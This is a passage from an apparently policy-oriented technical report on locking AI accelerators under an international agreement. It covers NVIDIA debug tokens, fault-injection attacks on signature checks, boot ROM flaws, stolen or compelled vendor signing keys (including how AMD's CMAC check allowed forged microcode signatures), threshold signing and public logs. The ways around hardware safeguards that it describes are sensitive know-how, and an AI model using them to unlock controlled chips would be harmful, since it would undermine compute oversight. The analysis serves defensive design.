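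NVIDIA documents the process in more detail for its network adapters, switches and cables. NVIDIA's *mlxtokengenerator* describes a tool that collects the device's details in a file. A dedicated server signs the file, and the operator then applies it to the device. The tool offers six types of token. Four of them are customer tokens, debug tokens and a challenge-based version of each, according to NVIDIA's *Generating Firmware Secure and NV LifeCycle Configurations Files*. The challenge is a request to the device for fresh data, which the signed token must match. The other two types appear to be for remote use, since NVIDIA also describes remote token sessions that last for a set time unless an operator ends them early.

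A customer-support token can give someone access without defeating secure boot. On an adapter with secure firmware, diagnostic tools can normally read the control registers but not write to them. According to NVIDIA's *Secure Firmware Update*, the token restores write access and several functions for inspecting the adapter's internal data. New firmware must still pass the signature check, and direct access to the flash memory stays blocked. A similar token for a GPU might let an owner alter a permission check in memory while every signature remained valid. NVIDIA has not published what its GPU tokens unlock.

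Naming the device in each debug token and adding a nonce limit the harm from a stolen token, but they barely slow down anyone who can order signatures. NVIDIA's tool can prepare requests for all the adapters or switches it finds on a server and later match the signed tokens to them. A vendor willing to sign 16,000 tokens could unlock 16,000 devices, so an agreement would have to control the signing server. The parties could also have the accelerator require the module's signature on every debug token, as it would on an approval to start.

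### What a token leaves behind

The external security chip in a switch tray reports whether someone has installed a token, whether one is installed now, and a 32-bit count of installations. If an inspector reads a count of three in January and five in June, someone has installed a token twice in between, even if they removed it each time. The count would be strong evidence if nobody can reset it, but NVIDIA does not say whether anyone can.

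Network adapters record less about tokens. NVIDIA's *ConnectX-8 Measurements* lists two bits for each kind of token, which show whether it is in use and whether anyone has applied it since the last reset. An owner could therefore clear the record by resetting the adapter before an inspection. Version 1.1.0 of the report format did not include token status, so an inspector would also need to check which version the adapter uses.

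For the GPU itself, NVIDIA's attestation software reports whether debug facilities are enabled and whether secure boot is on, according to *GPU Claims*. A module could refuse to renew a licence unless debugging was off and secure boot was on. The claims do not include a count of past debug sessions, so an owner could enable debugging, alter the GPU and disable debugging again between reports. Frequent reports at unpredictable times would leave less time to do this, but a permanent counter like the one in the switch tray would be better.

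NVIDIA's *Operational Security Requirements*, part of its update guide for the DGX GB200 and GB300, also tells customers to clean up after debugging. After using a token on a compute tray, which holds GPUs and CPUs, the operator must remove the token and factory-reset the permanent storage of the management controllers and the CPU. NVIDIA doesn't give the reason, but somebody with debug access could presumably leave altered files that would outlast the token. The rule relies on the operator's honesty, so under an agreement, inspectors would have to watch the reset, or the module would have to withhold approval until it had evidence that the tray was clean.

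Inspectors should also expect some innocent changes to fuses. On some Hopper GPUs, NVIDIA burns fuses during diagnostics to switch off a faulty memory channel, which avoids sending the GPU back for repair. This changes the hardware measurements in the attestation report, and with some driver versions it can make attestation fail. NVIDIA therefore already has a way to burn certain fuses after a sale. A treaty body might use a similar method to install a module's key hash on chips that have a field for it, but it would have to make sure the owner could not use the method too.

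### Two debug vulnerabilities from 2025

On 4 September 2025, NVIDIA disclosed two vulnerabilities in which a misconfiguration could let an attacker set an unsafe debug access level. CVE-2025-23301 concerns the VBIOS, the GPU's start-up firmware, which is stored in flash. CVE-2025-23302 concerns the LS10, which Confident Security's *Open-Sourcing go-nvtrust* identifies as an NVSwitch chip, which connects GPUs.

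Both vulnerabilities affect all releases up to and including 1.7.1 on Hopper HGX and DGX systems and 1.2.0 on Blackwell ones, according to CIRCL's *FKIE_CVE-2025-23301* (2025) and GCVE (2025), which reproduce NVIDIA's records. NVIDIA rated each 4.2 out of 10, or medium, and listed denial of service as the possible result. An attack needed local access and was difficult to carry out. The American cybersecurity agency CISA recorded no known exploitation on the day of publication.

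Neither record describes a way to bypass secure boot or run unsigned firmware. NVIDIA scored the effect on confidentiality as none and on integrity as low. The vulnerabilities still matter for a lock, because they show that a setting outside the signature check can open debug access further than the vendor intended. The rating is also a poor measure of the danger under an agreement. It is lower partly because the attacker needs local access and an account on the machine, and an accelerator's owner has both.

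NVIDIA does not support downgrading Hopper systems in "Secure AI" use to version 1.7.1 or earlier. Since 1.7.1 is the last release affected by the vulnerabilities, NVIDIA may have chosen this cutoff to keep customers from reintroducing them. It has not said so, and the match could be a coincidence.

### How a disturbance can defeat a correct check

A signature check can give the wrong result even if its code is correct. At the end of the check, the processor compares two values and either continues or stops. If an attacker disturbs the chip at that moment, for example by briefly changing its supply voltage, the processor may skip an instruction or misread a value and continue with firmware it should have rejected. *InjectV* (2026), which describes a simulator for studying these attacks, notes that a single temporary fault can invalidate a protection.

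Most attempts fail or crash the chip, but an owner can restart it and try again. Designers therefore make the chip repeat important checks. If one attempt in 1,000 defeats a single check, and the checks fail independently, the average number of attempts needed to defeat k checks at one start is

1 ÷ (1/1,000)^k = 1,000^k.

At one attempt a second, that is about 17 minutes for one check, 12 days for two and 32 years for three. A forced wait of ten seconds after each failure would multiply these times by about ten.

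The checks are rarely as independent as this calculation assumes. *Caliptra Security Assessment* (Kisliakov, Puncer Kugler and colleagues, 2023), an audit by the security firm NCC Group for Microsoft, found that some of Caliptra's repeated comparisons ran at a predictable interval after the original. An attacker who could disturb the first comparison could probably disturb the second. Caliptra's developers added another comparison and a random delay, and the auditors confirmed the fix.

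Designers also avoid storing a decision as a single bit, because one flipped bit would reverse it. *Mjolnir* (MacDonald, Lundin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of OpenTitan, which represents true and false as hexadecimal 739 and 1D4. These differ in eight bits, so a fault would have to flip exactly those eight to turn one into the other.

### Sensors, testing and enclosures

Kisliakov and colleagues considered software defences of limited value, because they only lower an attack's success rate and an attacker who keeps the device can keep trying. Programmers also have to apply these defences in many places and can easily miss one. In the version the auditors examined, Caliptra's main defence covered only functions the developers had marked for protection, and it did not cover reads from fuses and registers.

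Kisliakov and colleagues recommended adding sensors to the chip that detect abnormal voltage or current, or circuits whose timing fails before the rest of the chip's does. When one of these triggers, the chip can reset itself before it acts on a bad result. The threshold is hard to set on an AI accelerator because its power draw rises and falls sharply during ordinary training. A very sensitive sensor could halt legitimate jobs, while a less sensitive one might miss an attack. One answer is to make the sensors most sensitive during start-up and permission checks, when the matrix units are idle or the firmware can pause them.

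A chip-maker can look for weak points before manufacture. *Emulation-based System-on-Chip Security Verification* (2026) describes running the chip's design on an emulator, flipping bits in registers and memory, and checking whether the protections respond. This is faster than software simulation, so engineers can try many more faults. But they cannot try every combination of time and place, and the finished chip may respond to a real disturbance differently from the emulated design. The parties would also want an independent laboratory to test finished chips, and to retest them whenever the vendor changes the design.

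An enclosure keeps the owner away from the chip's power connections and surface. It has to let in electricity and data and let out several hundred watts of heat, so it cannot seal the accelerator off completely. Filters and regulators inside the enclosure would make it harder to disturb the chip through its power supply.

If the accelerator needs secrets to run, the enclosure only has to erase them when someone opens it. In a co-signature design, however, the chip checks signatures with a public key, so an owner who makes it skip the check needs no secret. The enclosure would therefore have to disable the accelerator permanently, and a false alarm would destroy an expensive chip.

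### Flaws in the boot ROM

A flaw in the boot ROM may let an owner run unapproved firmware without disturbing the chip. As Apple found with the iPhone, the vendor cannot repair such a flaw in chips it has already sold. MacDonald and colleagues point out that it cannot repair flaws in the circuit design of those chips either.

Some chips allow limited patches to their ROM, which helps only if the patching feature is itself secure. *SoK* (2024), a survey of security in Arm's Cortex-M microcontrollers, describes a family of NXP chips whose ROM patching hardware contained two vulnerabilities. One of them let unprivileged software gain control it should not have had.

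The best time to find a ROM flaw is therefore before manufacture, and independent audits find them. Kisliakov's team spent 30 person-days auditing Caliptra in August and September 2023 and reported 26 issues. One of the two high-risk issues was in the ROM. It could have let a malicious component elsewhere on the chip make Caliptra verify a genuine image and then run a different one. Caliptra's developers fixed it by mid-October.

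Even so, the flaw that OSV recorded in the version 2.1 ROM in 2026 also allowed a change between verification and loading. An audit covers only the version the auditors saw, and later features add code they did not review.

AI agents now make such audits cheaper. MacDonald and colleagues built a system called Mjolnir that gives its agents each project's threat model and has them reproduce suspected flaws with the project's own tests. Maintainers confirmed 64 of Mjolnir's findings as previously unknown security bugs in six firmware and circuit designs from Caliptra, OpenTitan and a related project, OpenPRoT. Some are missing safeguards that an attacker could exploit only with some further capability, so not every bug would by itself let an attacker unlock a chip.

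The system still misses many bugs. With the stronger of the two models tested, it found 17 of 34 known bugs in Caliptra's core firmware. With the weaker one, it found 10, after its own reviewing agents wrongly dismissed eight others. Repeated scans also gave different results, with 16 of the 25 issues found over five runs appearing in only one run. The parties would have to scan a design many times and keep human auditors.

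A state that wants to break the lock can use similar agents. Both sides can start as soon as the code is public, but defenders can correct a ROM only until the chip is manufactured, while attackers can keep looking for flaws for as long as the chip is in use. Publishing the code early, with time and money for outside scrutiny before production, would favour the defenders.

### Work on each chip and flaws that open a product line

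The number of accelerators an owner can unlock depends mostly on how much work they have to repeat for each chip. If finding a method takes F days and applying it takes c days per chip, unlocking n chips takes F + nc days. F is nearly all of that time in a small laboratory experiment, but c usually matters more when there are 16,000 accelerators to unlock.

| Way round | What one success unlocks | Work for each further chip | What repairs it |
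|---|---|---|---|
| Disturbing one permission check | One chip, perhaps only until the next check | The same work again | More repeated checks through new firmware, or better sensors in new chips |
| A debug token for one device | That device, until someone removes the token | Another signed token | Control of the signing server |
| Extracting a secret from a chip | One chip if the secret is unique, or every chip that shares it | Little or none if the secret is shared | New secrets, if the chips can accept them |
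| A flaw in updatable firmware | Every chip that accepts that release | Copying a file | A new release and a higher minimum version |
| A flaw in the boot ROM | Every chip with that ROM | Little, unless it needs physical access | New silicon |

Fault attacks become less attractive when the accelerator repeats its permission checks. Suppose it takes ten minutes on average to induce a fault that gets one chip through one check. To keep 16,000 chips running on daily licences, an owner would need about 111 sets of equipment working continuously. With hourly licences, the owner would need nearly 2,700. The chips would also be in working servers, where the equipment is hard to attach and a failed attempt could crash the training job.

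This protection disappears if a single induced fault lets the owner replace the firmware that makes the later checks. The accelerator might then run until its next restart, and the owner would have to induce the fault again only a few times a year. The part that counts down the allowance should therefore be separate from the processor that runs replaceable firmware.

A difficult physical attack on a few chips can also make all the others easy to attack. If it gives the owner a copy of the ROM or firmware, the owner can search that copy for the kind of flaw Rohlf warned about.

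### Thousands of off-switches on one chip

All the locks described so far depend on a few decisive checks, often made by a single processor. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposed replacing this single point of failure with thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, spread across the accelerator. Each block controls some essential operation nearby, such as addition or the routing of data, and works independently of the others:

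1. When the chip powers on, the block's allowance is zero, so it blocks its operation.
2. The block generates a 128-bit nonce, which the chip passes to whoever authorises its use.
3. The authoriser signs a licence for that nonce.
4. The block verifies the signature with a public key built into its circuits and increases its allowance.
5. Each operation reduces the allowance by one. At zero, the block stops its part of the chip again.

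An external module could be the authoriser. It would not need to trust the firmware that carries the messages, because every block checks its own licence. An owner who defeated the boot ROM would control the chip's firmware, but the arithmetic and data paths would stay blocked.

To use the accelerator, the owner would have to defeat most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them. If each attempt on a block worked 99% of the time, the chance of defeating 1,000 independent blocks would be 0.99^1,000, or about one in 23,000. Petrie also suggests that the blocks check at random times, so that one disturbance cannot affect them all at once. Editing the circuits would also be slow, because the smallest features on advanced chips are finer than most common editing tools can resolve.

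Two things could undermine this calculation. Accelerators are built to work with some of their cores switched off, so an owner who unlocked half the blocks might still be able to use half the chip. Petrie proposes auditing the layout to make sure that several blocks guard every path for computation or data. The blocks may also fail together. If they all have the same design, a mistake in it is repeated thousands of times, and the calculation no longer applies.

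Petrie therefore recommends mixing several designs on each chip. Some blocks could use a counter in fuses instead of random numbers, and others could use secret keys instead of public ones. In another design, which needs no cryptography, each block shares 10,000 secret bits with the authoriser, and each monthly licence must reveal the 50 bits that a new nonce selects. After 100 licences, an eavesdropper would know at most half the bits. They would have to guess about 25 of the 50 in the next licence, which would take roughly a year at one guess a second.

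Factory test circuits could also be a weakness shared by all the blocks, though Petrie's list of attacks does not include them. The factory has to test the blocks, and its equipment may be able to set the values inside them. If one command could set all these values on a finished chip, an owner who reopened test access might fill every allowance at once. To prevent this, the blocks would need to permanently reject test commands after manufacture.

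The blocks would take up little space. Petrie estimates that each needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use at most 400 million, or 0.5% of the 80 billion on an H100. The signing load would be larger than for a single check but still manageable. Licensing 16,000 such accelerators once a day would take 160 million signatures, or about 1,850 a second.

The chips would also have to send out more data. Petrie estimates that the nonces would total about 10 kilobytes, but 10,000 blocks with 16-byte nonces would produce 160 kilobytes. Owners of isolated data centres may worry that someone could hide stolen information in the nonces, which are supposed to look random.

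The main drawback is that none of this can be added to existing accelerators. Designers would have to fit thousands of blocks into a crowded layout without slowing the chip, and a mistake in the blocks could stop legitimate work. The public key would also be fixed in the silicon, so an owner couldn't replace it, but the parties couldn't change it later either. Petrie accepts that new hardware takes years to design and manufacture, and longer to replace older chips.

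Petrie's design is also meant mainly to stop an attacker weaker than a state: a secret project with about $1 billion that tries to unlock 10,000 chips or more. Petrie treats defending against a state that openly attacks its own accelerators as a more ambitious goal. A state might have helped to design or manufacture the chips, so Petrie recommends that auditors take apart a random sample and compare the circuits with the agreed design.

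## What if the vendor's signing keys are stolen, misused or compelled?

An owner who can get the vendor's signature on a file of their choice doesn't need to tamper with the chip or find a flaw in it. A thief might sign the file with a stolen key, an employee might add it to the files waiting to be signed, or a government might order the vendor to sign it. The accelerator accepts the file in all three cases, because a valid signature proves only that someone used the private key.

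### What the vendor's keys can unlock

A vendor signs firmware, debug tokens and the certificates that identify genuine chips. A careful vendor uses a different key for each job, so that stealing one doesn't expose the others. How much harm someone could do with each key depends on how the accelerator is locked.

| What someone does with the vendor's key | Permission check in firmware | Key release | Co-signature checked by boot ROM |
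|---|---|---|---|
| Signs firmware that ignores the module | Every chip that accepts the file runs freely | Chips run freely if they accept unencrypted firmware, or a content key from anyone | Chips still refuse to start |
| Signs debug tokens | The owner can raise the allowance in memory | The owner can copy the decrypted firmware | The owner can alter a running chip, unless opening the debug port stops it |
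| Certifies a false device | The owner can fake a clean report for an unlocked chip | A computer posing as a chip can obtain the firmware key | The owner can fake reports, but real chips still need approval |

When the permission check is in replaceable firmware, the vendor's key is enough to remove it. A thief could take the current release, change the few instructions that make the check, give the file a high version number and sign it.

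If the boot ROM requires the module's signature, someone with the vendor's key can't remove that requirement, because nobody can rewrite the ROM. The module would not approve altered firmware, because the firmware's hash would not be on the approved list. A thief would also need the module's key, which the parties can keep in another country.

On chips that accept vendor-signed ROM patches, or that let the vendor erase the second key for repairs, anyone with the vendor's signing key can turn off the second-signature check. These chips should therefore require the module's signature on ROM patches and erase commands too.

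False certificates are easier to guard against. When the parties pair an accelerator with a module, the module can record that chip's public identity key and then reject any other key, whatever certificate comes with it. A stolen certificate-signing key would then be useful only for chips the parties hadn't yet paired.

### Incidents since 2021

Public failures of signing systems are common, though few involve GPUs and none appears to involve a stolen key for data-centre accelerator firmware.

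| Incident | Cause | What it affected |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA's mining limit, 2021 | Error | Driver for a gaming GPU |
| NVIDIA's certificates, 2022 | Theft | Windows software |
| Lenovo supplier's keys, 2022 | Data breach | PC and server start-up firmware |
| MSI's keys, 2023 | Theft | PC start-up firmware and debug access |
| PKfail, disclosed 2024 | Error and poor key management | PC and server start-up settings |
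| Clevo's keys, 2025 | Error | Laptop start-up firmware |
| AMD's microcode check, disclosed 2025 | Poor design | CPU microcode |

The 2021 mining-limit failure is the closest case to what a treaty body would worry about, and it required no theft. NVIDIA had said that a secure handshake between the driver, the GPU and its start-up firmware protected the limit. The driver that lifted the limit came from NVIDIA, so it passed every check.

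A year later, the extortion group Lapsus$ stole data from NVIDIA, including code-signing certificates and their private keys. Attackers signed malware with them within days. The certificates had already expired, but according to ITPro's *Leaked Nvidia certificates used to sign malware bypassing Windows detection* (2022), Windows would still install drivers signed with them. Stopping this required adding the certificates to Microsoft's revocation list. Sophos' *Signed driver malware moves up the software trust chain* later connected the leak to a malicious driver that carried one of the certificates, by then revoked.

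These certificates authenticate software to Windows, not firmware to a GPU. Venafi's *Nvidia code signing certificates stolen* recounts that Lapsus$ threatened to leak a folder of hardware files unless NVIDIA published firmware removing the mining limit from its whole 30 series. This suggests that the group had no firmware key, since it would not have needed NVIDIA's help if it could sign that firmware itself. The demand also shows that someone can try to extort a signature without ever having the key.

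### Leaked keys for PC firmware

PC makers have lost control of the kind of key that Lapsus$ apparently didn't have. Intel's Boot Guard, a secure boot system for PCs, relies on the computer manufacturer's signing key. The manufacturer stores a hash of its public key in fuses, and the processor rejects start-up firmware whose signatures don't trace back to that key.

In 2023, a ransomware group took 1.5 terabytes of data from the Taiwanese manufacturer MSI and published private keys from it. The firmware security company Binarly counted firmware signing keys for 57 products and Boot Guard keys for 166 (*Leaked MSI Source Code with Intel OEM Keys*, 2023). Binarly also examined the firmware on MSI's website and found no sign that the thieves had planted malicious code. But anyone could now use the leaked keys to sign firmware that the affected computers would accept.

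Binarly found that one key in the same leak could sign parts of the start-up firmware and also the tokens that unlock debugging of the manufacturer's parts of the system. The key turned up on devices from HP, Lenovo and three other companies. Binarly thought it might be left over from development, in which case finished products should reject it. On an accelerator, a thief with a key like this could get around the lock either by signing firmware or by unlocking debugging.

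Keys also spread between companies before anyone steals them. After a breach at a Lenovo supplier in 2022, Binarly found one of the leaked Boot Guard keys in use on both Intel and Supermicro devices. In *Repeatable Supply Chain Security Failures in Firmware Key Management*, Matrosov and Pagani (2025) report that the laptop maker Clevo's Boot Guard private keys were inside a firmware update package. They explain that devices stay vulnerable to leaks from years earlier because the key's hash is in the fuses, where nobody can change it.

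In the PKfail incident, several computer makers, including Dell, Lenovo and the server company Supermicro, shipped products with keys meant only for testing. American Megatrends, which supplies start-up firmware to PC makers, had given them sample firmware with a test key named "DO NOT TRUST". One of the private keys was in a public code repository from January to June 2023. According to Schneier on Security's *Compromising the Secure Boot Process* (2024), only a four-character password protected it.

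Binarly's *PKFail* (2024) reported hundreds of affected products. Matrosov and Pagani found keys not meant for production in 10% of 80,000 firmware images spanning more than ten years. The problem was easier to repair than MSI's because this key is stored in rewritable memory. CERT/CC, which coordinates responses to software flaws, points owners to firmware updates and a tool that replaces the key. By October 2025, Matrosov and Pagani were finding almost no new firmware with the problem.

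An accelerator's owner who wants to break a lock would not install a repair for a leaked signing key. If the chip's verification key is rewritable, the owner could also replace it with their own. Storing the verification key in fuses prevents that, but a leaked signing key then stays valid permanently unless the designer has provided spare keys.

### How AMD's signature check failed

The flaw in AMD's CPUs let researchers forge signatures without stealing the private key. AMD's Zen processors accept only AMD-signed changes to their microcode, which controls how they carry out instructions. A signature covers a file's hash, so the system is safe only if nobody can construct two files with the same hash.

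AMD used a function called CMAC in place of a proper hash. CMAC works through a file in blocks, using a secret key K. After block mᵢ, its running value is

xᵢ = E_K(xᵢ₋₁ ⊕ mᵢ),

where E_K means encryption with K. Someone who knows K can calculate every running value. Suppose they change an earlier block, so that the running value becomes y instead of xᵢ₋₁. They can then replace the next block with mᵢ ⊕ xᵢ₋₁ ⊕ y. The y cancels out, the running value returns to xᵢ, and the final result is the same as for the original file.

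Every affected CPU needed K to check signatures, so extracting it from one CPU was enough. *AMD Microcode Signature Verification Vulnerability* (Solar Designer, 2025) quotes the Google researchers' finding that K was even easier to obtain because it was an example key published in a NIST standard, and that AMD had reused it from the first Zen generation to at least the fourth. The researchers made new public keys with the same CMAC result as AMD's genuine one, which let them sign their own microcode.

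Google reported the flaw to AMD in September 2024, and AMD sent its customers a fix that December that replaces the faulty function. The companies announced the flaw on 3 February 2025. Ubuntu's *EntrySign* (2026) explains that a complete repair needs new start-up firmware from the computer's manufacturer, and that the flaw extends to the fifth Zen generation. In April 2026, Ubuntu was still preparing related changes for its older releases.

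This flaw was in CPUs, but an accelerator could have one like it. A second signature wouldn't help if the chip used the same faulty hash function for both, since a forged file could match the hash the module had approved. It would be safer for the vendor's and the module's signatures to use different hash functions, and for both states to test the code that checks the signatures.

### Keeping a key in hardware

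Matrosov and Pagani blame several of these failures on private keys that companies stored unencrypted or behind weak passwords. They recommend hardware security modules. These devices create a private key, keep it inside and sign files on request, so a thief who copied every file on the vendor's network would not get the key.

Thieves could still get signatures by taking over a computer that is allowed to request them. The signing hardware receives only a hash of the firmware, so it can't detect whether the firmware contains a permission check. Vendors can keep this hardware disconnected from the internet and require two employees to approve each request. Those precautions would stop many thieves, but not a government that can give orders to both employees.

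### Splitting the power to sign

Several organisations can share a signing key so that none of them can use it alone. In an m-of-n scheme, n organisations hold shares and any m of them can sign together.

A two-of-two signature can be illustrated using RSA with small numbers. Take N = 33, a public exponent of 3 and a private exponent of 7. (A real N has about 900 digits.) If the firmware's hash is 4, the ordinary signature is 4^7 mod 33 = 16. The parties can split the private exponent into shares of 13 and 14. These add up to 27 instead of 7, which works because exponents that differ by 20 give the same result for this N.

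1. The first holder computes 4^13 mod 33 = 31.
2. The second holder computes 4^14 mod 33 = 25.
3. Anyone can multiply the results: 31 × 25 = 775, and 775 mod 33 = 16.
4. The chip checks that 16^3 mod 33 = 4, as it would for any signature.

In shared signing, neither holder reveals their share of the key, and the accelerator checks the signature as if one holder had made it. Shared signing could therefore work with chips already in use. But the vendor has had the whole key for those chips since before it sold them, and nobody can prove that the vendor has destroyed every copy. For new chips, the parties could create the shares together, so that the complete private key never exists in one place.

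Sharing greatly reduces the risk of theft. Suppose each of three holders has an independent 1% chance of losing its share to a thief in a given year. If any two shares are enough to sign, the chance that a thief gets at least two is

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003,

or about one in 3,400, compared with one in 100 for a single key. A patient thief could steal one share this year and another in five years' time. The holders can prevent this by changing their shares regularly without changing the key. In the example, 13 and 14 could become 16 and 11, which still add up to 27. A stolen 13 would not work with the new 11.

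### Who holds the shares

A thief who breaks into one organisation holding a share of the signing key may be no closer to breaking into another, so thefts of different shares can be roughly independent. Political control is not independent in this way, because a state that can give orders to three holders controls all three shares, even if the holders are separate organisations.

If a signature requires m of n shares, a state that controls k shares can sign alone when k is at least m, and can block a signature when n − k is less than m. If two rival states hold k shares each and there are no other shareholders, n − k equals k, so any threshold high enough to stop one state from signing alone also lets each state block the other. Avoiding both problems requires shareholders that neither state controls.

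| Shares | Signatures needed | Who can sign without state B? | Can B block a release alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One each for A and B | 2 | Nobody | Yes |
| One each for A, B and A's vendor | 2 | A, if it can give its vendor orders | No |
| Two each for A and B, one for a neutral body | 3 | A and the neutral body | No |
| Two each for A and B, one each for three neutral bodies | 5 | A and all three neutral bodies | No |

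The second row gives B almost nothing, although it looks balanced. The third depends entirely on one neutral body, which both states would have good reason to infiltrate or threaten. The last row is safer because A would need to win over all three neutral bodies, though B could now block a release with the help of just one of them.

Neutral bodies would also need staff who can review firmware. If a body signed whatever it received, someone who had stolen the vendor's keys would have to get a second signature, but nobody would have checked the firmware. Few countries outside the two blocs have many engineers with experience of accelerator firmware, and some of those engineers probably work for the vendors.

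The power to block matters most when a fix is urgent. Suppose researchers find a flaw that lets outsiders read data from accelerators in B's data centres. A's intelligence service may already be using the flaw, so A has a reason to ask for another month of review. AMD took nearly three months to get its microcode fix to customers, even without rival states involved.

One compromise is to require fewer signatures for temporary use. Three of the seven shares might be enough for the module to approve an urgent fix for two weeks, but keeping it would take five. If the other holders found something wrong, the module would stop approving the release. This works only if the allowance is counted down somewhere the new firmware can't reach. Otherwise, a hostile "fix" could keep running. The temporary route is also less secure, because A could sign a release with the help of one neutral body.

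### Public logs and matching builds

A public log lists every release the vendor signs, and the vendor can add entries but not remove them. This makes it harder for the vendor to secretly sign a special release for one customer. Google keeps such a log for software on its Pixel phones.

The log's operator hashes each release, then repeatedly hashes the results in pairs until one hash remains. That last hash changes if anyone alters any entry. To prove that a release is in the log, the operator supplies the other hashes needed to recalculate the last one. This takes three hashes for a log with eight releases and 20 for a log with a million. Each state would keep its own record of the last hash and compare it with the other's to check that the operator had shown them both the same list.

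The module can require such a proof before approving a start, which blocks unlogged releases if the boot ROM requires the module's approval. If the chip needs only the vendor's signature, an unlogged release will still run, and the log helps only when an inspector sees an attestation report containing a hash that isn't in the log. A log could also cover debug tokens and device certificates, so that the other parties could question unusual activity, such as the vendor signing 16,000 debug tokens in a week.

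A log records that a release exists but not what it does. To check what it does, each shareholder needs the source code and a reproducible build, meaning that anyone who compiles the same code with the same tools gets an identical file. Each shareholder then hashes the file it compiled and signs only that hash. This prevents the vendor from showing inspectors clean code and submitting a different file for signing.

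Ordinary software builds often fail this test because of trivial details, such as a date or folder name inserted by the compiler, that change the hash. Engineers can remove these differences, but the vendor would also have to share its compiler and other tools, which could add hidden code. A matching build also doesn't reveal a deliberate flaw that looks like a mistake, and a skilled programmer could probably hide one in so much code.

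### Revoking a stolen key

If someone steals a signing key despite all this, the accelerator has to stop accepting it. A chip can store the hash of a list of several public keys and have a fuse for each key that permanently disables that key when burned. The vendor signs with the first key, and if that key is stolen, it switches to the second and burns the first key's fuse.

The vendor can replace a Caliptra elliptic-curve signing key only three times, because only four of Caliptra's 40 revocation fuses are for keys of that kind. Caliptra's boot ROM never treats the last key on the list as revoked, so the vendor could not disable that key if someone stole it. If the vendor keeps all four private keys in one vault, one theft could compromise them all, so it should create and store them separately.

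Revocation also disables every genuine release signed with the old key. Before anyone burns the fuse, the vendor has to re-sign its current firmware and recovery images, and owners have to install them. Doing this out of order could leave thousands of accelerators unable to start.

As with raising the minimum version, an owner can avoid the revocation by not installing the update. If the chip needs the module's co-signature to start, the module can withhold it until the chip reports that it has burned the fuse. If only the firmware checks for the module's permission, an owner who has the stolen key can load firmware that omits the check and leave the fuse unburned.

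Even owners who are willing to apply a revocation may hear about it late. PCs use a list called dbx to reject start-up software that is no longer trustworthy. According to Matrosov and Pagani, Microsoft added entries to its version in July 2024 to block a known secure boot bypass. The industry forum that published the list for other companies didn't include those entries, and devices that relied on the forum's version remained exposed for about six months. An agreement would need a single list and a deadline for applying it.

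### What a government could order

The US government has already tried to force a company to sign software. In February 2016, a US court ordered Apple to create software that would help the FBI guess the passcode of a dead gunman's iPhone. The phone would have accepted the software only with Apple's signature. Apple refused, and the government dropped the case the next month after finding another way in, so the courts never settled whether the government could force Apple to comply. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations to assist the state's intelligence work.

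An order about accelerators might be secret, and the vendor might not object. The government could ask for any of these:

- **Firmware that frees its own country's chips.** If the lock is a permission check in NVIDIA's firmware, Washington could have NVIDIA sign a release without the check on the day it left an agreement. American accelerators would run freely, while Chinese owners of the same chips would need a copy of the file.
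- **Firmware that harms the other side's chips.** A release might stop them on a certain date or make small errors in their arithmetic. The other state would have to install it first, but it might do so to fix a security flaw.
- **Tokens or certificates for a few devices.** These are easier to keep quiet than a release, because only a handful of people need to have them.
- **No signature at all.** The vendor could withhold security fixes from a rival state, whose own engineers can't sign replacements.

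A co-signature enforced by the boot ROM would block the first two, provided the module needs both states' consent and the other state's experts notice the problem with the release. It can't make a vendor sign, so a state that depended on foreign accelerators might ask for the source code and a share of the vendor's key, or ask that another organisation sign fixes if the vendor stopped. Vendors would resist this because that access could reveal a great deal about their designs.

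Suppose instead that each state mostly uses accelerators from its own companies, with NVIDIA on one side and Huawei on the other. Each government then has the most influence over the keys meant to restrain it, so a permission check in firmware would bind a state only as long as it chose to comply. The other side would have to insist on a boot ROM that requires an outside signature, and take apart enough chips to be confident that the chips contain it.

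### Positions on built-in controls

NVIDIA's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* (August 2025) rejects any built-in control that could disable a GPU without the user's knowledge and consent. The company argues that such a control would create a single point of failure that hackers could exploit, and compares it to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake. It accepts monitoring and repair software that the customer knows about and agrees to.

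NVIDIA's main precedent is the Clipper Chip of 1993, an encryption device for which the US government would hold spare keys. Researchers found serious flaws in it. Two federal agencies would each hold part of every key, but this did little for anyone who distrusted the government itself.

These objections are strongest against a secret switch controlled by one country. A lock that two states agreed on, inspected and controlled together would be neither secret nor one-sided. It would still raise the concern about a single point of failure, because one bad module update could stop every chip at once, but the key NVIDIA uses to sign firmware today raises the same concern.

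The Chinese government has objected to American control of chips in China. heise online's *Nvidia's response to China* reports that the Cyberspace Administration of China accused NVIDIA of building kill switches and extensive tracking into its accelerators. Regulators summoned the company's executives over the H20, a version of the H100 made for China, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs*. NVIDIA denied the accusations. Beijing would probably reject a lock that relied on NVIDIA's signature alone, but the dispute doesn't show how it would view a module that it helped to control.

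American supporters of chip security laws also say they don't want kill switches. *The Chip Security Act*, by the CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that backs the bill, quotes an earlier version of the bill, which could not be read as requiring a mechanism that hinders a chip's functions, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". The group wants to know where chips are, so that smugglers can't take them to China unnoticed.

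The version of the Chip Security Act that a House committee passed in 2026 would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require a security mechanism on exported chips. The mechanism could be software, firmware, hardware or physical, according to the definition quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026). Rehman objects that "periodic" audits would count, since owners who know when inspectors are coming can move the evidence. If the department chose firmware instead, NVIDIA would be signing code whose purpose the US government had set, though the government would have done so openly and under a published law.

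Members of Congress introduced the bill in May 2025. Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reported that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it on 26 March 2026, a week after prosecutors charged a co-founder of Super Micro with diverting NVIDIA chips to China. By July, it was due to go into the Senate's version of the annual defence bill, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026) from Senator Banks's office.

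On 3 December 2026, Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed a group of chip bills for the final defence package, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) lists the Chip Security Act among them and describes Scott's approval as the last that congressional leaders needed. The act was not yet law, but Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century. Unless the final text goes well beyond these versions, the act would help the US government find exported accelerators without giving anyone the power to stop them.
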